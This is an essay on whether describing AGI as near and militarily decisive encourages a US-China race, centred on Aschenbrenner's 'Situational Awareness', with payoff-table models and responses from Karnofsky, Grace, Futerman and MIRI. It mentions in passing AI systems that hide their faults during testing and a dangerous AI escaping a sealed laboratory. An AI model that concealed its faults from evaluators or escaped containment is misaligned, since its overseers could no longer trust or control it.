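# Avoiding AGI hype that encourages an international race

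## "Situational Awareness" and the argument about AGI hype

Some advocates of slowing AI development argue that when prominent people describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as close, immensely powerful and decisive in the rivalry between states, governments hurry to build it first and so will not agree to slow down. They therefore ask others who share their aim to avoid such talk, and above all calls for a new Manhattan Project.

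AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some writers, such as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears that the other will get there first. In this debate, the two sides are nearly always the United States and China. Companies and countries can also move fast for profit or prestige without racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count an actor as racing if its AI policy is driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before others. They judged that no race to AGI had yet begun under this strict definition. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace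 of frontier AI development, from a short delay to a moratorium.

### Aschenbrenner's essay

The argument gained most of its force as a criticism of "Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had graduated from Columbia University at nineteen and later worked at OpenAI. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) notes that he belonged to the company's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (The New Atlantis) relates his account of the firing, in which he asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, so he had a financial stake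 in his forecast.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast AGI by extending recent trends. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. The computing power behind such models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of roughly 3.2) a year, and algorithms were becoming more efficient at about the same rate. Together, these gains give a factor of ten each year and ten thousand over four years. Developers were also "unhobbling" the models, for example by turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks. Aschenbrenner argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected even faster progress after that, because hundreds of millions of AGIs could do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would bring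 superintelligence before 2030.

His political argument rests on what he thought superintelligence would do to military power. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let whoever held it eliminate a rival's nuclear forces. China was behind in 2024, but he expected that once its leaders took AGI seriously, it would compete by building power plants and data centres faster and by stealing American algorithms. He granted that a tight race would be the most dangerous situation, and concluded that the United States needed a long lead.

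In the chapter "The Project", Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would take charge of AGI in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to find trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought outright nationalisation was possible but unnecessary, since the laboratories might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He insisted that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", but he also made a recommendation when he wrote that an earlier start seems better if a government project is inevitable. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of the essay's forecasts up to May 2026, found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies, though some of the deadlines run to 2028 and beyond.

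Aschenbrenner closed the essay, in *Parting Thoughts*, with a creed he called "AGI realism". Its three tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". The last covers war and loss of control over AI, risks he thought serious but manageable. He discussed a pause in a few sentences. He credited the "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, with seeing AGI coming early, but called their proposals "naive and unworkable" and said the need for American leadership ruled out simply pausing. Critics on LessWrong and the EA Forum, discussion sites used by many people concerned about AI risk, soon replied that such an essay helps to produce the race it predicts.

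### What the Manhattan Project comparison implies

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. Fear that Germany would build one first drove the early work. As Aschenbrenner pointed out, neither the vice-president nor Congress as a whole knew about it. In its peak year the project cost about 0.4% of American GDP, roughly the same share as the Apollo moon programme at its height. Writers on AI policy sometimes call a state-funded crash programme on this scale a sprint.

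Calling for a Manhattan Project for AGI therefore means asking for much more than money. The comparison implies secrecy, which keeps outside scientists and the public from judging the risks, and an urgent contest with an enemy, which makes caution look like lost time. Some people use the phrase more narrowly. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses it to mean a project that the US government initiates, that pools private computing resources, and that takes up a share of GDP similar to that of the wartime programme or Apollo. That definition doesn't require secrecy or a rival, though the official proposals Epoch AI was analysing did refer to racing.

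The analogy may also be a poor guide to the technology. A LessWrong post, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, argues that AGI could be "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of products. A state could then keep its military secrets without controlling the whole industry that supplies the input, as it already does with most military technologies. If AGI develops this way, the atomic bomb is the exception, and a government takeover is much less certain than Aschenbrenner supposed.

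### The argument, premise by premise

Stripped down, the case against such talk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A race raises the danger from AI and makes a slowdown harder. (Claim of fact.)
2. Whether states race depends partly on what their leaders believe about AGI and about each other. (Claim of fact.)
3. Prominent talk about AGI shapes those beliefs. (Claim of fact.)
4. So people who want a slowdown should avoid talk that encourages a race. (Advice.)

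Evidence could disprove any of the first three claims. The advice to avoid hype also assumes that talk about AGI does more harm by encouraging rivalry than good by warning people. People who do not want a slowdown have no reason to follow it.

Premise 1 is the best supported. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: the other side may win it, it may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. War becomes more likely because AI capabilities, unlike missiles, are hard to count, so each side may misjudge the balance of power or fear that it is about to shift permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how racing makes loss of control more likely. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is the newest for half as long, so safety researchers have half the time to learn from it before a more capable one replaces it. Racing also makes it harder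 to stop. A test that reveals a dangerous system does little good if competition keeps developers from holding the system back, so making a slowdown harder also makes the race more dangerous.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence. It reports on a game in which unsafe development was faster but riskier. Participants who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often than those who were behind. Participants' general taste for risk did not significantly predict their later choices once the analysis accounted for race position and the history of play. These were exploratory analyses of individuals in a stylised game, and governments make decisions in very different conditions. The results also give some support to Aschenbrenner's argument for a long American lead, which was that a secure leader has room to be careful.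 Specialists in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether the race is the greatest risk or the ambiguous period before AGI is worse.

How far premise 2 holds depends on which game governments think they are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma in which two states each choose to race or hold back. The upper half of the table shows the payoffs, of which only the order matters. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A state that accepts these payoffs will therefore race even if it is sure that its rival won't, so reports about the rival's plans make no difference. Talk can still matter, because it can persuade leaders that these payoffs are the right ones. The payoff of 4 for racing alone depends on the belief that AGI gives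 its owner decisive power over everyone else.

| Payoff to one state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** hold back | 3 | 0 |
| race | 4 | 2 |
| **If racing alone is also dangerous:** hold back | 3 | 0 |
| race | 2 | 1 |

The argument about hype is strongest when leaders take loss of control seriously enough that even an unopposed dash for AGI looks worse to them than mutual restraint. The lower half of the table gives one such set of numbers, under which each government does best by matching its rival, whether that means holding back or racing. If *p* is the chance that the rival will race, holding back is worth 3 − 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2 − *p*, so racing becomes the better choice once *p* passes one half. A government that raised its estimate of *p* from 40% to 60% after a series of alarming speeches would start to race, and its rival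 would then have good reason to do the same. Both would end up with 1 instead of the 3 they could have had by holding back.

Premise 3 is the hardest to establish, and Aschenbrenner's own story is evidence against it. He expected visible leaps in AI capability to alert both Washington and Beijing. If those leaps are what persuade governments, then writing about AGI slightly changes when a race happens but hardly affects whether it happens. The timing of events in Washington supports the premise, since a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI five months after the essay came out. But the idea was older than the essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says people in Silicon Valley had discussed a government project for years, and credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China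 is racing to superintelligence now, but think that it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold.

### Three things that critics call hype

Some critics use "hype" in its usual sense of exaggeration. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, treats the superintelligence scenario "AI 2027" as "speculative science fiction". This complaint has become weaker against *Situational Awareness*, because the review that found its political forecasts unfulfilled also found most of its technical forecasts correct or on course by May 2026.

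A true claim can also encourage rivalry. If someone says, accurately, that AI will soon transform military power, every defence ministry will want to act on it. Warnings can have the same effect. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations" to develop and control it. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, likewise argue that the race framing draws its power more from its ability to become self-fulfilling than from its accuracy.

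There are also explicit calls to beat China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces them through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Aschenbrenner's "the United States must win" is another such call.

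In this debate, race-inducing hype means any talk about AI that leads states to hurry, whether or not it is true. It can include exaggeration, calls to beat China, and true statements about what AI can do or soon will. Everyone agrees that exaggeration is a fault, and a call to beat China is a policy demand that a writer can drop without hiding any facts about AI. True statements are harder to give up, because the advice then amounts to saying less than one knows, or at least choosing very carefully what to emphasize.

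### The worry before 2024

The argument over race rhetoric predates Aschenbrenner. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, and China set itself the goal of leading the field by 2030. That November Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, finished a short paper on the language that such ambitions were encouraging. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate sources of risk. The distinction matters because the story can do damage before anyone is racing. They considered harms including cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. The paper jointly won the best paper award at a leading conference on AI and ethics. *Killer Apps* (2019), from CNAS, a Washington think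 tank on security policy, similarly argued that the emerging story of an "AI arms race" got the risks wrong and added new ones.

Those early warnings mostly concerned AI in general, when AGI still looked remote. In slides from 2019, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge described AGI as speculative but said it might one day seem imminent, and asked whether the race would then change so that there could no longer be many winners. Five years later, Aschenbrenner told a wide audience that AGI was imminent and gave a date for it.

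## The case for avoiding talk that encourages a race

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described how a well-meant warning about AI can backfire. A speaker tries to convince a friend that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it in a hurry would be dangerous. The second point means little to anyone who doubts the first, so the speaker starts with the power of AI. The friend accepts that point, which is easier to grasp, but misses the one about danger and sets out to make sure that the right people or the right country build powerful AI first.

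In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has adopted the competition frame ("who builds it first?") rather than the caution frame ("could we all lose by building it too fast?"). He gave reasons to expect this in an earlier essay on his blog Cold Takes, *How to make the best of the most important century?* People find it more stirring to help the good guys win than to avoid a disaster that nobody intends, and they are too sure who the good guys are. Helping a favoured country or company get ahead can be exciting and lucrative. A hostile government is also easier to fear than a machine with the wrong goals, which sounds to many people like science fiction.

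Karnofsky worried most about national security officials. He thought governments are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and pay much less attention to dangers that threaten the whole world, such as pandemics. An official who thinks this way and hears that AI is dangerous may conclude that "we've gotta build it first". Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like his story happen in several significant cases, but he named none of them, so outsiders can't check how often warnings have this effect or whether the listeners would have hurried anyway.

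He took both frames seriously. Someone who mainly wants caution might still want one country to hurry now so that it can slow down later, which was also Aschenbrenner's argument for a long American lead. Much depends on how hard it is to solve the alignment problem, which is to build AI that pursues the goals its designers intend. If it is easy, who builds AGI first matters a great deal, but if it is very hard, haste is the greater danger. Cold Takes cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others above 95%.

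### Three beliefs that talk can change

Talk can alter other beliefs besides a government's estimate of what its rival will do. The following example, with invented numbers, adds two more. If two countries both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With *p* again standing for the chance that the rival races, holding back yields 4 − 4*p* on average and racing yields 3 − 2*p*, so racing is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half.

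Now suppose that essays and speeches persuade leaders that AGI would bring decisive military power, and the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 5 − 4*p*, which is always 1 more than holding back, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Finally, if leaders also come to believe that any race could end with everyone losing control of AI, no matter who is racing, then every outcome in which at least one country races is worth 2 less. Holding back is now worth 4 − 6*p*, racing is worth 3 − 4*p*, and the threshold returns to one half.

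| What leaders believe | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Racing pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | *p* > 1/2 |
| The prize is larger | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | always |
| The prize is larger, and any race endangers everyone | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 | *p* > 1/2 |

Talk can therefore encourage a race by making the rival look more aggressive or the prize look bigger, and discourage one by making the shared danger look worse. A speaker who conveys only the size of the prize leaves leaders in the middle row, where Karnofsky's friend ended up.

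However, warnings about the shared danger give a country no reason to hold back against a rival that is certain to race, because in the bottom row the loss also falls on a country that holds back. Raising the loss from 2 to 4 moves the threshold to three quarters, but no loss is large enough to move it to 1. The exception is when two racers are more dangerous than one, since a country could then reduce the danger by staying out.

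Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had worked through similar games before the argument over Aschenbrenner. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a game in which each player owns goods worth ten, building AI costs one, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Building is always the better choice if it carries no other danger, and never the better choice if it is certain to destroy everything. At a 50% chance of destruction, each player does best by copying the other. Her payoffs imply that copying is best between about 45% and 90%, with building always better below that range and never better above it. Grace stressed that the numbers were made up. She argued that people who call the situation an arms race have assumed an answer to how dangerous the technology is.

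Grace also questioned whether holding back against a racing rival is so bad. In a more detailed model, a country divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the benefit of its safety work passes to its rival. She tried a case in which the rival puts no effort into safety and unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Putting everything into safety reduced the country's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero but was still the best choice, because it made the likely winner much safer. The result depends on the rival using safety research that it did not do itself. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build their own mathematical model and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

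### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they count against racing. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing the United States. The American project might stay secret, but that is implausible for something so large. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety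 work.

The other two dangers follow from the idea of a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. A sudden jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. And if a system can overpower every foreign army, the few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

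Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman argue, both states would rather hold back together than win. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side races only for fear that the other will. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text makes sense only if a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, racing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival races is above eight in nine, so even quite unreliable inspections could sustain an agreement. They expect inspection to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centres, though they accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far less computing power. They also expect such a project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which looks doubtful if companies reach superintelligence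 through a series of ordinary commercial models.

The paper gives an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, with results that Washington considers just as bad. A government that wants to minimise the chance of disaster will go ahead. It would hold back if it came to believe that the Chinese risk was below 10%, or that the risk from its own system was above 20%. Some governments might accept even worse odds. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

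If Katzke and Futerman are right, leaders who understand the whole situation will want restraint, and the danger comes from leaders who understand only part of it. Gideon Futerman developed this idea on the EA Forum in 2025. He argued that a government that has hardly noticed AGI might still slow AI down for everyday reasons such as lost jobs, and one that fully understands superintelligence might stop out of fear. He thought the worst case was a government in between, whose officials see that AGI could be decisive but think the threat is China rather than the AI. He added that national security arguments for slowing down are fragile, because they fail if officials believe that they can hide or fortify their own data centres, or that China is doing so.

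### National security and the security of humanity

Futerman had criticised Aschenbrenner on the same forum soon after "Situational Awareness" appeared. He began with securitisation, a theory from international relations about how issues come to be treated as security matters. This happens when someone with authority declares an issue a threat to survival and demands extraordinary measures, and the relevant audience accepts the claim. The number of deaths alone does not determine whether an issue is treated this way. Nobody expects a country to bomb a power station just across the border because its air pollution kills ten of the country's people a year, but the country might bomb a launch site in the same place after a missile kills five.

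People who want to protect their nation see a rival state as the threat and strength as the natural remedy, while those who want to protect all of humanity can see the technology itself as the threat and mutual restraint as the remedy. Scholars call the second framing macrosecuritisation. Futerman took his evidence from Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto examined ten attempts to treat something as a threat to all humanity, including efforts on the international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that attempts failed when the great powers could not agree that the common danger came first, and that in each significant failure concern for national survival had outweighed concern for humanity.

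Futerman then tried to show which kind of story Aschenbrenner was telling by counting words in the essay. He found 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of 7 uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to AGI's danger to humanity, and three were about an "existential race" with China. Word counts are crude, since a writer can discuss losing control of AI without using the word "humanity". Still, two of the three tenets in the creed that ends the essay are about American security and leadership.

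Finally, Futerman argued that a national framing rules out a pause. Once officials think the country's survival depends on having AGI first, stopping looks like surrender. They make decisions in secret, where scientists worried about safety have less influence, and they lose the trust in other states that a joint project would need. Futerman doubted that a government driven by fear to build a long lead would then use it to be careful, as Aschenbrenner hoped, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb programme had failed. He also thought Aschenbrenner had made a pause look harder than it was, because if AGI needs vast state funding, governments can delay it by not providing the money.

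For these reasons Futerman rejected Aschenbrenner's claim to be describing the future, and argued that the essay helped to bring that future about. A commenter on LessWrong made the same objection with an analogy. If a popular map shows a town where there is none, and buyers and sellers travel there expecting to find it, they create a town because of the map. A race can begin the same way, because each side only needs to believe that the other has started. The analogy does not extend to the technical forecast, since believing in superintelligence won't produce it if the methods for building it don't work.

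### How much Sears's cases can show

Sears's cases support a weaker conclusion than Futerman's. They show that governments sometimes act on a common danger, since Futerman counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. But there are only ten cases, and they overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the same rivalries and governments recur. One of the ten is AI, whose outcome was still open in 2023.

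It is also hard to tell whether talk of national survival causes rivalry or results from it. When two powers already distrust each other, their leaders will both talk this way and refuse to disarm. Different language might not have changed the distrust or the refusal. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) think that researchers have struggled to explain why efforts to treat nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to humanity have failed. They attribute the failure to the system of sovereign states. In their account, treating a danger as a threat to all humanity ends up challenging that system, so policymakers working within it tend to persuade themselves that humanity can live with the danger indefinitely. They find this tendency in both the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

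Matthew Rendall's article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) raises another possible explanation for the nuclear case, the bomb's perceived benefits. If leaders kept nuclear weapons partly because they thought the weapons did some good, a speaker who spoke of the danger to humanity instead of the nation would still have had to persuade them to give up something they valued. The same is true of AGI, which could bring economic and medical benefits as well as military ones.

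National security concerns have also led to restraint in some cases. Futerman later cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. *The Manhattan Trap*, which he co-wrote, itself argues for restraint on national security grounds. A national framing therefore does not rule out a pause. Sears's study supports the weaker claim that such a framing has often gone together with failure and is a risky choice for someone who wants a slowdown.

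### What speakers should say instead

Karnofsky, Grace and Futerman all argue for caution in building AI, but they give different advice about how to talk about it. None of them recommends the simplest course, which is to keep quiet about AGI. Karnofsky argued that people could do better than to avoid spreading messages altogether, though he admitted that the option was tempting. He also disagreed that raising awareness of AI's dangers had so far done more harm than good.

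Grace's essay is closer to a call for public discussion than for a low profile. She wrote that discussing a slowdown was nearly taboo among people worried about AI, and she wanted to end that taboo. The reasons for silence she reported were mostly about keeping the goodwill of AI researchers. For example, she cited Eliezer Yudkowsky on the worry that spreading fear would alienate the top laboratories. Her own list of ways to slow AI down includes going on television, writing opinion pieces, producing vivid demonstrations of the risks and stigmatizing reckless work.

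Grace also thought that people in this debate too often speak as though only Americans were listening. If fear of China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is well placed to propose that both slow down, and someone could suggest this to people there. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and she found dealing with them much like dealing with researchers in the United States.

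Karnofsky had mixed feelings about spreading two messages on their own: that powerful AI is important and may come soon, and that AI is dangerous in some unspecified way. The second is a problem because people tend to hear "dangerous" as "powerful". He preferred messages that explain how AI could harm the people who build it, since that gives listeners a reason not to build it first. He also wanted people to understand that an AI might behave well in tests only because it had learned to hide its faults. Speakers should aim these explanations at people who already listen to them, such as friends or regular readers, and continue until the listener could defend the position in a detailed argument, which slogans and viral posts rarely achieve.

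Futerman wants warnings on a much larger scale. He wrote in 2024 that the public seemed in many ways to take the risks more seriously than governments did, so it was dangerous to settle AGI policy in secret. He thought governments could adopt sensible precautions, such as protecting AI models from theft, through ordinary politics. In 2025 he called for a professional media effort to prepare the public for a "warning shot", an incident that reveals how dangerous AI can be. He feared that otherwise people would blame terrorists or China and demand more powerful AI for their own side.

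In early 2025, another critic on the EA Forum accepted that some security talk was unavoidable but wanted it to be more precise. Governments could treat the unrestricted release of very capable models, or the use of AI in weapons, as a security problem without treating every advance in AI as one. The critic thought the American reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek lacked this precision because it dwelt on the company's nationality and paid too little attention to the open release of its model.

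These recommendations can conflict. Most viewers of a television appearance that Grace or Futerman would welcome might take away only the half of the message that Karnofsky feared. Saying less also has drawbacks. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will be less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it, but also more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

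## The case for speaking openly about AGI

Two groups reject the advice to say less about AGI, and they want opposite policies. Aschenbrenner and others think a race is coming whatever anyone says, and they want the United States to prepare to win it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied AI risk for two decades, wants a worldwide halt and thinks governments won't agree to one unless far more people hear how dangerous AGI could be.

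### Preparing for a race that is coming anyway

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected signs such as the early automation of software engineering and companies worth ten trillion dollars to alert Beijing as well as Washington. He compared China in 2024 to Google just after ChatGPT came out. Google looked far behind OpenAI, but it was a serious competitor a year and a half after it turned its attention to the problem. If he was right that these signs would alert Beijing anyway, keeping quiet about AGI mainly makes it harder to prepare for the race.

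Aschenbrenner thought the most urgent preparation was to protect secrets. He credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and thought the American advantage in them might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought security at the laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal the algorithms, and that someone could explain the essential recipe in an hour's phone call. A thief who took a finished model would not need to train one. He expected key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months unless the laboratories locked them down. One practical reason to tell companies and governments that they are guarding something extremely valuable is that few will pay for that kind of security unless they believe it.

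A lead also gives a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be about two years ahead when AI began to improve itself rapidly, often called an intelligence explosion. It could then pause development for six months to check that its systems were safe, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. With a lead of two months it could do neither. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. Cold War arms control left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. With AI, a country that broke the agreement might gain an overwhelming advantage within months. He therefore wanted to offer China a deal only once America was clearly winning. Under the deal, China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a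 promise not to interfere in its affairs.

Others continue to make this argument. In an essay on two possible outcomes for 2028, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, argues that democracies must lead in AI and mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has pointed to signs that China is starting to take AGI seriously. According to Roussel and colleagues, it cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

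The plan is weakest at the point where the leader is supposed to slow down. Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of only months could be decisive, and officials who believe that will be reluctant to give up six months. Futerman doubts that a fearful government would be so careful because, as he argued in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a state can build such a lead only by treating AGI as a matter of national survival, and it would have to stop treating it that way to use the lead for safety. Security officials can also believe they are in a close race when they are far ahead, as many Americans did in the late 1950s when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues add that some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. They also point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want a safety regime, while the Trump administration has shown little concern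 about alignment.

Futerman's few historical examples don't prove that states never use a lead to be more cautious, and players who were ahead in the experimental AI race game did behave more safely. But Aschenbrenner said little about what would make a frightened government change its attitude.

### Warning more loudly in order to slow down

On 29 May 2024, days before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy aimed at persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. MIRI thought they would do so only if policymakers understood that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including the policymakers' own children. Otherwise, it expected legislators to bargain any law down to an ineffective compromise. More modestly, MIRI also asked for an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that would let governments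 halt dangerous projects if they later decided to.

MIRI wanted to reach the general public because elected politicians try to please their voters. It also hoped to persuade policy advisers who think carefully about risk, particularly those with national security experience, the listeners who had worried Karnofsky most.

Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It replied that plenty of organisations already were, that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that a watered-down message could never justify drastic measures. It accepted that some people might stop inviting its staff to meetings. It also asked insiders who had kept quiet about AI risk for years to start talking to their friends and families. MIRI offered reasons for this approach but little evidence that it works, and admitted that it was hard to measure the effect of its articles and interviews.

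Rob Bensinger of MIRI took the same approach in his response to Aschenbrenner. He agreed that superintelligence was probably 5 or 15 years away rather than 50, that it could kill everyone, and that the laboratories needed much better security. He also praised the essay for its candor. But he thought nobody would know how to control superintelligence that soon, so a country that built it would be building a doomsday device. He wanted the United States to lead an alliance to prohibit it. As a first step, governments could confine frontier development to a few monitored computing clusters, with the same rules for every signatory and no exemptions for governments, so that they could shut it down later.

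One reader objected that plans almost never work if they start by getting everyone to agree. Bensinger answered that Aschenbrenner's plan demanded much more. It needed several scientific breakthroughs within a few years in a slow-moving field, and a large bureaucracy that made almost no mistakes. He compared this to solving a thirty-digit combination lock. He said a ban instead needs governments to push hard in one direction, as they often do with less dangerous technologies. He also thought the Chinese government had little desire for AGI, so Aschenbrenner was imagining a future problem into being and then looking for a complicated way out of it.

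Their disagreement, like the choice between Karnofsky's two frames, depends heavily on how likely disaster is. In 2023, Aschenbrenner reportedly put the chance at 5%, while the reader who challenged Bensinger took MIRI's figure to be about 90%.

A commenter on LessWrong gave another reason to explain how the danger would arise, as Karnofsky recommended. A government might want to build a dangerous AI in a sealed laboratory to learn what its enemies could do with one. The more dangerous it thought the AI was, the more it would spend, unless it also believed the AI could escape. Roussel and colleagues argue that losing control already looks worse than it used to, which in their model makes a moratorium more attractive to states. This supports louder warnings about losing control, but not louder talk about AI's power in general.

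Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* explains why Karnofsky thought raising awareness had not done net harm. He imagined a world in which nobody had tried. It might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody in it would know about the major risks or be working on them, and he thought that would be worse. Nobody can observe that world to check his judgement, which he made in January 2023, well over a year before Aschenbrenner's essay.

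If advocates stopped talking about AGI, companies would continue. *AGI Hype*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI companies benefit from a focus on AGI even if it never arrives, because policymakers who are busy with it neglect copyright, transparency and the concentration of power. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas the tobacco industry answered bad news about smoking by calling for more research. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that talk of AGI makes it seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about current harms.

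These critics would prefer less talk of AGI from everyone. But if such talk is so useful to the companies, they will continue whatever advocates do, and advocates who stop talking will remove only the warnings. Another LessWrong writer thought it was bizarre to suspect that the warnings are a marketing ploy, because the public would probably demand an end to the industry if it really believed that AI was likely to destroy the world. Both views can be partly right, because a vague sense of danger makes a product sound impressive, while a specific and credible account of how it might kill its makers hurts the business.

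### Honesty and the choice of frame

Some people would object to silence even if it worked, partly because a forecast does not become false when other people misuse it. A commenter on *AGI Hype* who expected AGI soon argued that even if companies exploit such predictions, that is not evidence of when AGI will arrive. The post's author replied that policymakers should weigh research from across the field rather than rely on the companies' word.

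Another reason for speaking openly is trust. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) complained on the EA Forum that many people in AI safety privately wanted AGI development to stop but publicly promoted milder measures. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. They argued that anyone who hides beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even for a good cause. Hiding these beliefs also hurt their campaign, because opponents could tell them that most of the AI safety community did not want a stop, and every person who kept quiet made it harder for others to speak.

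Several readers thought this went too far. One observed that someone who wants a 20-dollar minimum wage can honestly campaign for 15, as long as they don't deny wanting 20. Another suspected that many of the supposed liars simply disagreed with Leahy and Alfour. If silence counts as evidence of deceit, people who sincerely favour milder measures will struggle to defend themselves.

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then moved on to jobs, and Altman answered about those. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm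 to the world". He did not mention extinction, though he may have said nothing false.

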